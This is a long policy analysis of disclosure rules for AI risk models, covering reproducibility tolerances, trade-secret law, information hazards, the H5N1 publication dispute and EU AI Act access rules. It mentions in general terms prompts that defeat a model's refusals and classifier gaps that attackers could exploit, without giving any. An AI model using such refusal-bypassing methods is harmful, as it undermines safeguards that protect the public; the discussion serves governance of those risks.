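A rerun with the same files, seed and software should reproduce every reported figure to the last digit. Simple multiplications should also match exactly once both sides have agreed where to round. The $102 million and $104 million in the ransomware baseline would fail this test for a harmless reason, but the reviewer should have to find that reason before accepting the result.

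If the reviewer uses another seed or rewrites the code, the new result should differ from the original by no more than chance would produce. For a simulated mean, two correct runs will differ by less than about 2.8 × s / √n in 95 cases out of 100, where s is the standard deviation of the individual draws and n is the number of draws. In the voice fraud case, a simulation that picks one of the five experts at random has a standard deviation of €11.3 million, because the fifth expert's loss is much larger than the others. With 100,000 draws, two runs should agree to within €0.1 million, or 1%. With 1,000 draws, they could differ by €1 million by chance. A flat tolerance of 5% would be too loose for the longer simulation and too strict for the shorter one.

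The tolerance must also be smaller than the gap between the result and the threshold. If the developer had used the geometric mean of the rates, its result would have been €5.5 million, and a tolerance of 10% would have let a reviewer who got €4.99 million report a match, even though only one of the two results passes the threshold. More draws will reduce the difference caused by chance. If the two results still fall on different sides of the threshold, the reviewer should report a mismatch.

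If a reviewer generates fresh answers from the simulated experts, the tolerance has to be wider, and it has to apply to the total because small differences in the parameters compound. Murray and colleagues compared their language model's estimates based on Cybench with those based on BountyBench, and found that pairs of estimates were within 5.73% of each other. If six parameters were all 5.73% higher, their product would be about 40% higher. The developer could run the whole simulated panel many times and publish the spread of totals, and a reviewer's total should fall within it.

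Two correct calculations can differ because they include different kinds of uncertainty. SaferAI's simulation covers uncertainty about the true rates but leaves out chance variation from year to year. If the true success rate in the voice fraud case were exactly 5%, criminals would succeed 10 times in an average year, but could succeed about 4 to 16 times in a given year, with losses from €1.6 million to €6.4 million. A reviewer who included this variation would report the same mean as the developer but a wider range. The developer should specify in the package which kind of uncertainty the range covers.

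### Freezing the version behind the decision

Risk models change often. SaferAI's figures for current AI come from simulations it ran in October 2025, and it expects to update them as new test scores appear. Anyone who entered today's scores would get a different total. A reviewer needs the version the developer had when it made its decision to tell whether a different total reflects an update or a failure to reproduce the original result.

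The developer can freeze that version by copying the whole package to storage that its staff can't edit and computing a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The document that approves the release should contain the hash and the result. The reviewer can then compute the hash again and confirm that the files are the ones the decision-makers relied on. A matching hash doesn't prove that the calculation is right, or that the developer didn't try other versions first, so the change log has to record any earlier versions. If the log shows that the team replaced the mean with the median the day before the decision, and the loss fell from €9.8 million to €4.0 million, the reviewer can ask why the team made the change.

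When someone finds an error after release, the developer should leave the frozen version unchanged, correct a copy and report both results, following the insurers' rule on changes. If the corrected loss is over the threshold, the developer also has to reopen the approval decision, because it was based on a wrong figure.

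## Trade secrets in a risk model

The files a reviewer needs to rerun a calculation would also interest a rival company. They include the prompts that got the best performance out of the AI model, scores from unreleased versions, and counts from usage logs. Developers tend to call all of this a trade secret, but the legal definition is narrower.

### What the law protects

EU Directive 2016/943 sets three conditions for information to be a trade secret. It must not be generally known or easily available to people who normally handle that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has similar conditions but is more exact about value. Under the act, the information must be valuable because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't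 readily find it out by proper means.

Marking information "confidential" helps meet only one of these conditions. Both laws cover combinations of information, so public facts can still qualify if nobody else has put them together in the same way. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, than for general or abstract information, because competitors can copy the details directly.

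The value condition is the hardest for a risk model to meet. Suppose a developer estimates that its AI model adds $60 million a year to ransomware losses. Disclosing the figure could drive away customers, but a rival couldn't build anything with it, so it would probably fail the US test. The EU directive's preamble is looser, since information counts as commercially valuable if disclosure would undermine the holder's business or financial interests. This gives a developer in Europe more room to argue that an unfavorable estimate is a trade secret.

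### Sorting the contents

| Content | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Strong | A rival could copy them |
| Compute used in training | Plausible for exact figures, weak for a range | Exact figures help a rival work out costs and methods |
| Unreleased capabilities | Strong until release | They reveal product plans |
| Elicitation techniques | Plausible | Prompts and tools that raise a test score could also improve a rival's product |
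| Internal usage figures | Plausible | They show which products and customers are growing |
| Security arrangements | Plausible | A rival could copy a good design, though intruders would gain more from it |
| Scenario structure | Weak | The steps of an attack come largely from public sources |
| General assumptions | Weak | They describe criminals, victims and markets |
| Combining rules | Weak | The mean and the median are in every textbook |

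The phone-check assumption in the invoice fraud example is about accounts departments, so a rival who read it would learn nothing about how to build an AI model. SaferAI's attack steps and combining rules are already public.

Some trade secret claims expire; a capability, for example, is no longer secret once customers use it. A reviewer who opens the frozen file a year later should therefore find less to protect than the developer did. A developer could give each claim an expiry date or name the event that would end it.

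Several items are borderline. The same part of an elicitation record might contain the full text of a prompt that took three weeks to write and the phrase "two engineers for three weeks, no fine-tuning". The developer can reasonably claim the prompt as a trade secret, but not the phrase, which describes the effort and reveals almost nothing else.

It is harder to decide whether the mapping from a test score to a probability is a trade secret. A developer may have paid a panel of experts to produce it, and a rival with a copy would save that money, so it has some commercial value. But the mapping concerns criminals' chances of success, not the AI model's design, and it can decide whether the AI model passes. A developer that claimed the mapping as a trade secret would be asking the public to accept a release based on a table no outsider can read.

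Readers can also calculate a figure that the developer left out. If a risk model includes both the number of accounts flagged for misuse (30) and the rate (one in two million), anyone can work out that the service has 60 million accounts. To keep the total secret, the developer would have to withhold the count or the rate, and the risk calculation may need both.

Some trade secrets in a risk model belong to someone other than the developer. If the developer licensed a private test, the test's designer may own the rights to the questions, and the developer may not be free to share them even with a reviewer it trusts.

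### Secrets in the hands of an authority

A company doesn't lose a trade secret by giving it to someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. The EU AI Act relies on this. Article 53 sets documentation duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) require authorities to treat whatever they obtain under those duties, "including trade secrets", according to the confidentiality rules of Article 78. Since the Act provides for authorities to receive trade secrets, secrecy alone is a poor reason for a developer to refuse to share information with them.

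Article 78 binds the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include an outside expert hired by the AI Office. They must protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code, except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, such as when a person reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

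Journalists and campaigners can still ask for the documents under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU institutions. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It normally consults the company before deciding. If only part of a document needs protection, the Commission must release the rest.

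The closest precedent is a medicines case, *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020). PTC Therapeutics objected when the European Medicines Agency decided to release a redacted clinical study report on one of its drugs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that such reports are not confidential by default, and that a company must explain specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. By that standard, a developer could probably justify withholding its elicitation prompts, but would struggle to justify withholding a combining rule.

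The AI Office might not have to apply that standard. In merger and state aid cases, EU courts have let the Commission presume that a whole file is confidential, partly because the rules for those cases restrict who may see the file. A developer would argue that Article 78 has the same effect, and an applicant would cite the medicines ruling against a presumption. If the developer is right, the presumption would protect the entire risk model, including everything in the weak rows of the table.

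Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information". To decide whether information was confidential, many courts from 1974 asked whether its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. It left open whether the promise is necessary.

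After *Argus Leader*, a developer may not need a trade secret to keep its records from the public. Even its choice between a mean and a median could count as confidential if it has never published its combining rules and the agency promises privacy. A 2016 amendment still imposes part of the harm test that the decision dropped, by requiring agencies to foresee harm before they withhold a record. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York read this as harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. California's SB 53 exempts the confidential summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law.

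*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's power to disclose health and safety data that Monsanto had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them, depending on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies had marked as trade secrets, so publishing those data could be a taking (a seizure of private property, for which the Constitution requires payment). Disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the new terms and accepted them in return for approval.

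The 1978 rules divided the material much as the table does. The agency could publish health and safety data even if they contained trade secrets, but it generally had to withhold manufacturing processes. A documentation standard for AI models could do something similar by stating in advance which parts of a risk model an authority might publish. Developers would then have little ground to complain if the authority published those parts of later submissions. The case is less clear for AI, because developers don't need approval to release an AI model and so get nothing in return for the submission.

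In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states, applied *Monsanto* to an Oregon law on drug prices. The law requires drug companies to report the reasons for large price increases, and lets the state publish trade secrets in those reports if the public interest requires it. The court rejected the industry's argument that every such publication would be a taking, because the economic effect would vary with the secret and with how much the state disclosed. A company could still sue over a particular disclosure.

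The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), one question is whether firms in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that the justices asked the federal government for its views in June 2026. The Supreme Court's docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), lists a brief from xAI, the AI developer behind the Grok chatbot.

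### xAI against California

xAI has a case of its own. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and how they cleaned it. It took effect in January 2026 and covers AI models released since 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak and is too vague.

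On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. The judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. xAI conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and did not claim that its own were unique, unusual in size or cleaned in a distinctive way. Courts in the Ninth Circuit expect a company to distinguish its secrets from general knowledge in the field.

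The ruling addressed what xAI had shown so far, and the company can still produce specific evidence. For a risk model, the equivalent of xAI's complaint would be a note stating that all elicitation methods are proprietary. A note that could withstand a similar challenge would describe a particular method, such as a way of splitting long tasks that raised the score from 24 practice networks to 32, and state that nobody has published it.

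xAI did better on free speech, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win, though not a likelihood. It appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

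The climate ruling may matter more for risk models than anything in xAI's case. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that on 9 November the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, because these are facts. The court found that requiring companies to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably violates the First Amendment, because those reports involve predictive and subjective judgements. An AI risk estimate is also a prediction, so a law that forced developers to publish their scenarios and assumptions might fail on free speech grounds, even though those items have the weakest claim to secrecy. A law that required them to publish test scores and numbers of runs would be safer. The ruling was preliminary, and one judge would have blocked the emissions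 rules as well. It also concerned publication, so it offers little guidance on confidential reports to a regulator.

### The developers' case and the replies

Developers worry that confidential files will leak. An authority that holds risk models from every major developer would be an attractive target for hackers, and Article 78's security duties can't rule out a theft. Oregon's record offers some reassurance that officials won't publish trade secrets, though it isn't evidence about theft. By December 2023 drug companies had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims in their reports, and by the time of the 2025 ruling the state had not published any of that information. The state's lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced officials' choices.

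Leaked training methods would do a developer lasting damage. Reviewers seldom need these methods, since a risk estimate depends mostly on what the AI model can do. When reviewers do need them, they could read them on the developer's premises. Leaking the rule a risk model uses to combine its inputs would not harm the developer, so fear of leaks can't justify withholding it from an authority.

In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI argues that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. A detailed account of training or elicitation could do that, but a risk model also contains assumptions that would not, such as how often accounts staff phone their suppliers. Rivals also have other ways to learn secrets. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret* (2026) reports that xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its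 engineers to obtain trade secrets. A judge dismissed that lawsuit, and xAI has appealed.

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their AB 2013 summaries without suing. If the state accepts those summaries, xAI will find it harder to argue that compliance destroys trade secrets. But the paper also describes the summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's, so they may show only that a developer can comply without revealing much.

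The chilling effect is the developers' best argument against publication. An analyst who expects journalists to read the file may leave out a doubt. If the investigator's objection in the invoice fraud register could end up in a headline, the next investigator might raise the point in conversation instead of writing it down. Trade secret law does not protect an objection to a general assumption, because the objection has no value to a competitor. Confidential review does protect it, because a reviewer can read it without the public seeing it.

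Reviewers can also make people cautious, especially if a regulator might use a candid note as evidence in a penalty case. A standard could reduce this caution by treating recorded objections as good practice and missing ones as a fault. Shorter reports would also protect candour. Oregon told the court that a drug company could explain a price increase with a list as brief as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". A developer that explained a risk estimate that briefly would fully protect its analysts, but no reviewer could use the explanation to trace a number.

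The public has the strongest interest in the items that determine the result of a release decision. In the voice fraud example, the developer fails its threshold if it uses the mean and passes if it uses the median, so no one can judge the decision without knowing the rule. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a statement on its brief against xAI's free speech claim, argues that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. The case for keeping combining rules and general assumptions secret is weak. However, a dangerous capability in an AI model that the company uses only in-house matters to the public and is also a genuine trade secret, so confidential review is probably the best available compromise.

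Confidential review works only if the authority can challenge excessive trade-secret claims. In Oregon, drug companies had made 4,865 claims in 1,112 price reports by May 2020, more than four per report, and an AI risk model has far more entries than a price report. A developer should have to make each claim separately and state what a rival could do with the information. An authority without enough staff to read those reasons would end up accepting nearly all the claims, much as if it allowed blanket claims.

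## Hazardous information in a risk model

A developer can publish its own trade secrets because it bears the loss. Other passages in a risk model would help someone break into a hospital's network or release a pathogen, and the people harmed would have no say in what the developer publishes.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The danger can come from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, or from a general idea that a skilled person can develop alone. Bostrom also described an attention hazard, in which a writer increases the risk by pointing to something that is already public. People who want to do harm have many options and have to work out which would succeed, so an analyst who identifies the worst vulnerabilities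 does that work for them.

### Why a good risk model is dangerous

A criminal who read the ransomware table would learn that the only step the AI model makes easier is getting into the network. A full risk model would also show which step most attackers fail at, which kinds of requests the classifiers miss, and which products don't run the classifiers.

The records most useful to a reviewer tend to be the most useful to an attacker. Sensitivity runs rank the steps by their effect on the harm, and the "effect if wrong" field in the assumption register shows which protection the result depends on. If Anthropic had listed its contractor platforms as unfiltered in January 2026, a reviewer could have pressed it to close the gap, but a malicious contractor could have exploited it. The same entry would have been far less dangerous after April 2026, when the gap had closed.

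The danger of disclosing a risk model varies by field. A gang that has carried out ransomware attacks for years already knows where its attacks fail, so a table of rough probabilities would teach it little. A would-be bioterrorist has probably never tried an attack before and would learn more from the equivalent table. Bostrom classified information hazards but didn't try to establish how common or serious they are, so a developer can't cite his paper as proof that a particular passage is dangerous.

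### Hazards and trade secrets

Bostrom distinguishes a firm's loss of intellectual property to a rival from the threat posed by an enemy who learns something useful. Developers should make the same distinction when they withhold information, because the two risks require different evidence and justify excluding different readers.

| | Trade secret | Hazardous information |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses if it spreads | The developer | People outside the company |
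| What the developer has to show | A rival could profit from it | Someone could use it to cause serious harm |
| Readers to keep out | Competitors | Possible attackers, and anyone who can't store it securely |
| When the claim ends | When the information becomes generally known | When a defence works, or the danger proves to be small |

A biosecurity specialist at a rival company could safely read about a weakness in a biology classifier but shouldn't see the developer's training methods. An accountant might be suited to review the usage figures but doesn't need to know about the classifier. Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets better than hazardous information, because a developer can sue for its losses if a reader leaks a secret, but a lawsuit doesn't help the victims if leaked information contributes to an attack.

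Some information is both commercially sensitive and hazardous. A prompt that gets an AI model to reveal its full ability in biology, for example, might be valuable to a competitor and useful to a terrorist. The developer should then make a separate claim for withholding it on each ground, because the hazard may end when the developer fixes the weakness the prompt exploits, while the commercial value remains. Separate claims also make it harder to pass off a commercial secret as a public danger, since reviewers may be more reluctant to challenge claims of danger.

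### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 the US government had to decide whether scientists should publish details that could help someone start a pandemic. H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infects people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature* and Fouchier's to *Science*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work but didn't realise that others could misuse the results until the teams submitted their papers.

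The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They argued that health officials everywhere needed to know that the virus could adapt to mammals, but far fewer people needed to know how.

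The journals would consider removing details from the papers only if flu researchers and health officials could still see the full versions, and in December 2011 the government promised to set up a secure system. Gottron and Shea list the questions this raised: who would store the information, how to vet readers (including scientists who had not yet entered the field), how to punish anyone who passed it on, and how to share it across borders. Scientists also discuss early results at conferences, long before anyone thinks of restricting them.

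Export law made sharing harder. US export controls exempt basic research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Research can lose that exemption if the government requires a security review before publication, and explaining it to a foreign student in an American laboratory may then require a licence. WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reported that export law was one of the legal complications that blocked the sharing system. KFF's *U.S. Gives Go-Ahead On Publication Of H5N1 Research* reported that the Dutch government considered using its own export law to stop Fouchier from publishing.

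A 2011 framework entitles countries that share flu viruses to share in the benefits of the research. Experts at the World Health Organization worried that countries would send fewer samples if the United States restricted the results, and in February 2012 they recommended full publication.

When the NSABB met again in March, it had revised manuscripts, new data on the virus and a classified briefing, but the government still had no sharing system. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after revisions. All 18 had read the same Fouchier manuscript, but the majority concluded that it would not enable misuse in the near term and the minority disagreed. Both papers appeared by the end of June, and the editors of *Nature* announced that they would not cut key details or limit access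 to select readers in future.

The NSABB called the need for such a system critical, though it didn't give the lack of one as a reason for changing its mind. It did consider the damage that secrecy would do to international cooperation. An AI developer has an easier problem because it has to reach only a handful of contracted reviewers and regulators, not every flu laboratory in the world. But it should arrange the vetting, storage and any export licence before it has anything to share. The NIH's late discovery also suggests that analysts should label hazardous passages as they write them.

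### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

US chemical plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances have to estimate how far the effects of their worst plausible accident would spread. People who live nearby have an interest in these estimates, but a national list of them would help an attacker choose a target. Congress restricted public access to the analyses in the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999).

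The current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*. Anyone can read the analyses on paper in a supervised reading room but can't remove or photocopy them. Visitors show photo identification, sign in and certify that they haven't seen the analyses for more than ten plants that month. Plants that could affect the area where they live or work don't count toward this limit. Local officials may also tell residents what an analysis contains, as long as they don't share it in the format of the plants' official filings or the government's database.

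These rules let people learn individual facts but make it slow to compile a full list. People can also check on a website whether a given address might be in a plant's danger zone. Aggregation is a concern for AI risk models too, because an attacker might combine a dozen individually harmless facts about safeguards to find the best way around them.

The government's online database includes the statistical model each plant used, the wind speed, terrain and release duration it assumed, and which safety systems it considered. The items permitted in the database don't include how far the chemical would spread or how many people it could reach. An outsider can therefore judge whether the assumptions are reasonable without learning which plants would cause the most deaths.

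Few people use the reading rooms. *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that the government set up 55 rooms but recorded only 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. None of the state and local agencies the EPA had contacted for an earlier filing had recorded a visit. Visitors have to go in person, and most federal rooms require an appointment. The EPA expects visits to keep falling, partly because people use the Right to Know website instead. Low demand may also be part of the explanation, and we can't tell from these figures whether the restrictions have ever prevented an attack. But a developer that offered a reading room for its risk model could easily get just as few visits, so a standard should name reviewers who have to read the restricted parts.

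### A test for hazardous content

After the bird flu dispute, the NSABB tried to define which research scientists should communicate differently, by cutting content, delaying publication or limiting who can read it. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four attributes of such research. It produces something that could do substantial harm to people or animals, the harm could happen soon, defences are missing or weak, and someone could misuse the research with little extra information and readily available skills and equipment.

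With small changes, the four attributes can serve as questions about each passage in a risk model. The reader should also ask whether the passage would be dangerous when combined with others, as with the chemical plants, and whether it would draw an attacker's attention to something obscure. Here is how the test might work for four passages.

| Passage | What decides it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
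| The kinds of dangerous request that a classifier misses | An attacker could use them immediately, and there is no defence until the developer fixes the classifier | Vetted reviewers only, until the fix |
| The share of dangerous test requests that the classifier misses | It doesn't reveal which requests get through | Publish |
| The step of a biological attack at which the AI model helps most | An attacker would need much more information, but it narrows the search | Vetted reviewers only |
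| The rule for combining experts' estimates | It helps nobody cause harm | Publish |

People will disagree about the harder cases. The NSABB wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments" and accepted that a study might need restriction even if it lacked one of the attributes. A developer should record who applied the test, any dissent, and the event that would change the answer, such as a fix to the classifier. The NSABB suggested that scientists might delay publishing a finding until a defence is widely available.

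Developers who apply the test honestly should find that most of a risk model passes. In 2012 the NIH reviewed 785 of its projects that used listed pathogens and toxins, including some of the most dangerous organisms known, and classed only 10 as research of concern. The true share could be higher, because the policy covered only seven types of experiment and the NIH may have been lenient in reviewing its own projects. Risk models may also contain more hazardous passages than an ordinary research project. Still, the figure supports making publication the default.

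### What developers withhold now

Published AI assessments omit much more than this test would require. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write that when a developer reports that outside testers found no dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or its reasons for the threshold. They also write that reports rating an AI model's risk to critical infrastructure, including from cyberattacks, describe their methods vaguely and rely only on tests run by the company's own staff. They describe these gaps in general terms and don't give a count of reports. Their description fits the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in company reports from 2025.

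Vishwarupe and colleagues' main case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, but key parts of the risk report were blacked out, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

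Government evaluators can see more of the evidence than private reviewers can. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that OpenAI lists the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among its outside evaluators. Some of the evidence for a risk estimate may be classified, as it was when security officials briefed the NSABB, and a government body can employ people with security clearances. A private reviewer could judge how good an AI model's answers on pathogens are, but might not be allowed to see intelligence on who is trying to obtain them. The public then has to rely on the evaluator's conclusion, so the evaluator should at least publish what it examined and how confident it is.

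Developers can also publish results from a substitute test that uses harmless or already public material instead of dangerous material. In an invented example, Vishwarupe and colleagues pair a confidential set of 2,400 dangerous prompts with a public set on which training raised an AI model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%. The public figure is easy to check, but it measures how often the AI model refuses, while the confidential claim is about how much help it gives once testers have relaxed its refusals. A good substitute would have to measure the same thing as the confidential test. The developer could show a reviewer that several AI models rank in the same order on both tests, and publish the substitute with that evidence.

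Developers have a third reason to keep test questions private, besides hazard and commercial value. Later AI models may train on public questions, and their scores would then no longer mean much. A developer with this concern should say so instead of calling the questions dangerous. It could then release them when it retires the test.

### Graded access and weaker claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of access for research papers that make safety claims about advanced AI models. Authors would publish test material by default. If publication would create a real risk, a confidential panel would examine the material and publish a statement on whether the material is adequate. The panel would have five to seven members when the material concerns weapons, cyberattacks or similar dangers, and it could decide that the authors should have published the material. If even a panel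 can't see the material, the authors would have to explain why, and they couldn't use the result to argue that an AI model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

That last condition is the most useful part for a standard on risk models. A developer could still withhold a dangerous test from everyone, but would have to give up any conclusion that depended on it. This may penalise developers most where the danger is greatest, since the most sensitive tests are the ones they most need to cite. But a conclusion that no qualified outsider can check deserves little weight, whatever the reason for the secrecy. Vishwarupe and colleagues also point out that defence agencies already have classified work peer reviewed, which suggests that a qualified reader usually exists.

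The proposal is for a scientific conference, and no one has tested it. Its authors would start with at most five papers a year in the confidential process, because the conference lacks secure facilities and the necessary legal agreements. They also acknowledge that few people are qualified to review this material and that some of those people have worked with the companies.

### Does the hazard extend to the method?

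The method of a risk model describes how analysts estimated harm. Someone who learns that five experts each gave a range, and that the developer took the mean, is no closer to making a weapon. Developers sometimes argue that they have to withhold how they assessed a danger as well as what they found. In the bird flu case, the NSABB did first want to publish the finding and remove the method, but that method described how to make the virus. The chemical plant rules are the better precedent for risk models, because the government publishes the calculation method and restricts the results.

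Details of the assessment method are sometimes hazardous themselves. Elicitation is part of the method, but a prompt that defeats an AI model's refusals can also be used for misuse. A scoring guide for a biology test may contain the correct answers. In both cases, the developer can report how long its engineers worked on the prompts and how biologists marked the answers, while showing the prompts and the answer key only to vetted reviewers.

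| Item | Usually safe to publish | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of tasks, runs and experts | Few, if the developer doesn't list the dangerous tasks |
| Scoring rule | Points available, pass mark, graders' qualifications and how often they disagreed | The answer key to a dangerous task |
| Threshold | The score or harm that would stop a release, and the reasons for it | The number of suspicious requests that triggers a ban, since an attacker could stay below it |
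| Uncertainty | The range around the result and what it covers | A breakdown that shows which safeguard is least reliable |
| Combining rule | All of it | None likely |

A reader can notice from pass marks and sample sizes alone that a developer used a test that was too easy or drew a strong conclusion from 12 tasks. Publishing the pass marks also makes it harder for the developer to change them later.

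Even a few redactions can reveal sensitive information. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. If a developer blacks out the probability for one step of an attack and prints the others, readers will guess that this step is the important one. The developer should therefore treat the probabilities for all steps in the same way.

The developer could also publish all the probabilities without naming the steps. In the ransomware example, it could list the pairs 0.5 and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and 0.3 and 0.3 in random order, with each pair giving a step's probability without and then with the AI model. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, readers could combine these with the numbers of attempts and the loss per attack to recompute the added loss of $37.5 million, without learning which step the AI model makes easier. However,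 they couldn't trace the figures to their sources, and an expert might recognise a step from its probability. For a biological scenario, where that guess could be dangerous, the developer should give the individual probabilities only to vetted reviewers and publish the total with its range.

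## Who sees what under the EU Code of Practice

A developer that publishes only the total risk for a biological scenario still has to decide who may read the probabilities behind it. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to show the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, but they don't have to give the public more than a summary. They commit to much less about how they record the calculation, so the AI Office may be entitled to read a record that the company never made.

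### A voluntary code under a binding law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code's list of objectives states that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

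Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with risk models. The experts who led the drafting had assumed this chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts warned that hundreds of AI models might exceed that threshold within a few years.

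In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it must demonstrate compliance another way for any of its models that fall under Article 55. Companies without such a model can also sign the safety and security chapter, and several of the smaller signatories probably did. The list is therefore a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office receives.

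### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand information and documents, obtain access to an AI model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

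The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedures. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping an AI model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received requests. Developers of AI models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

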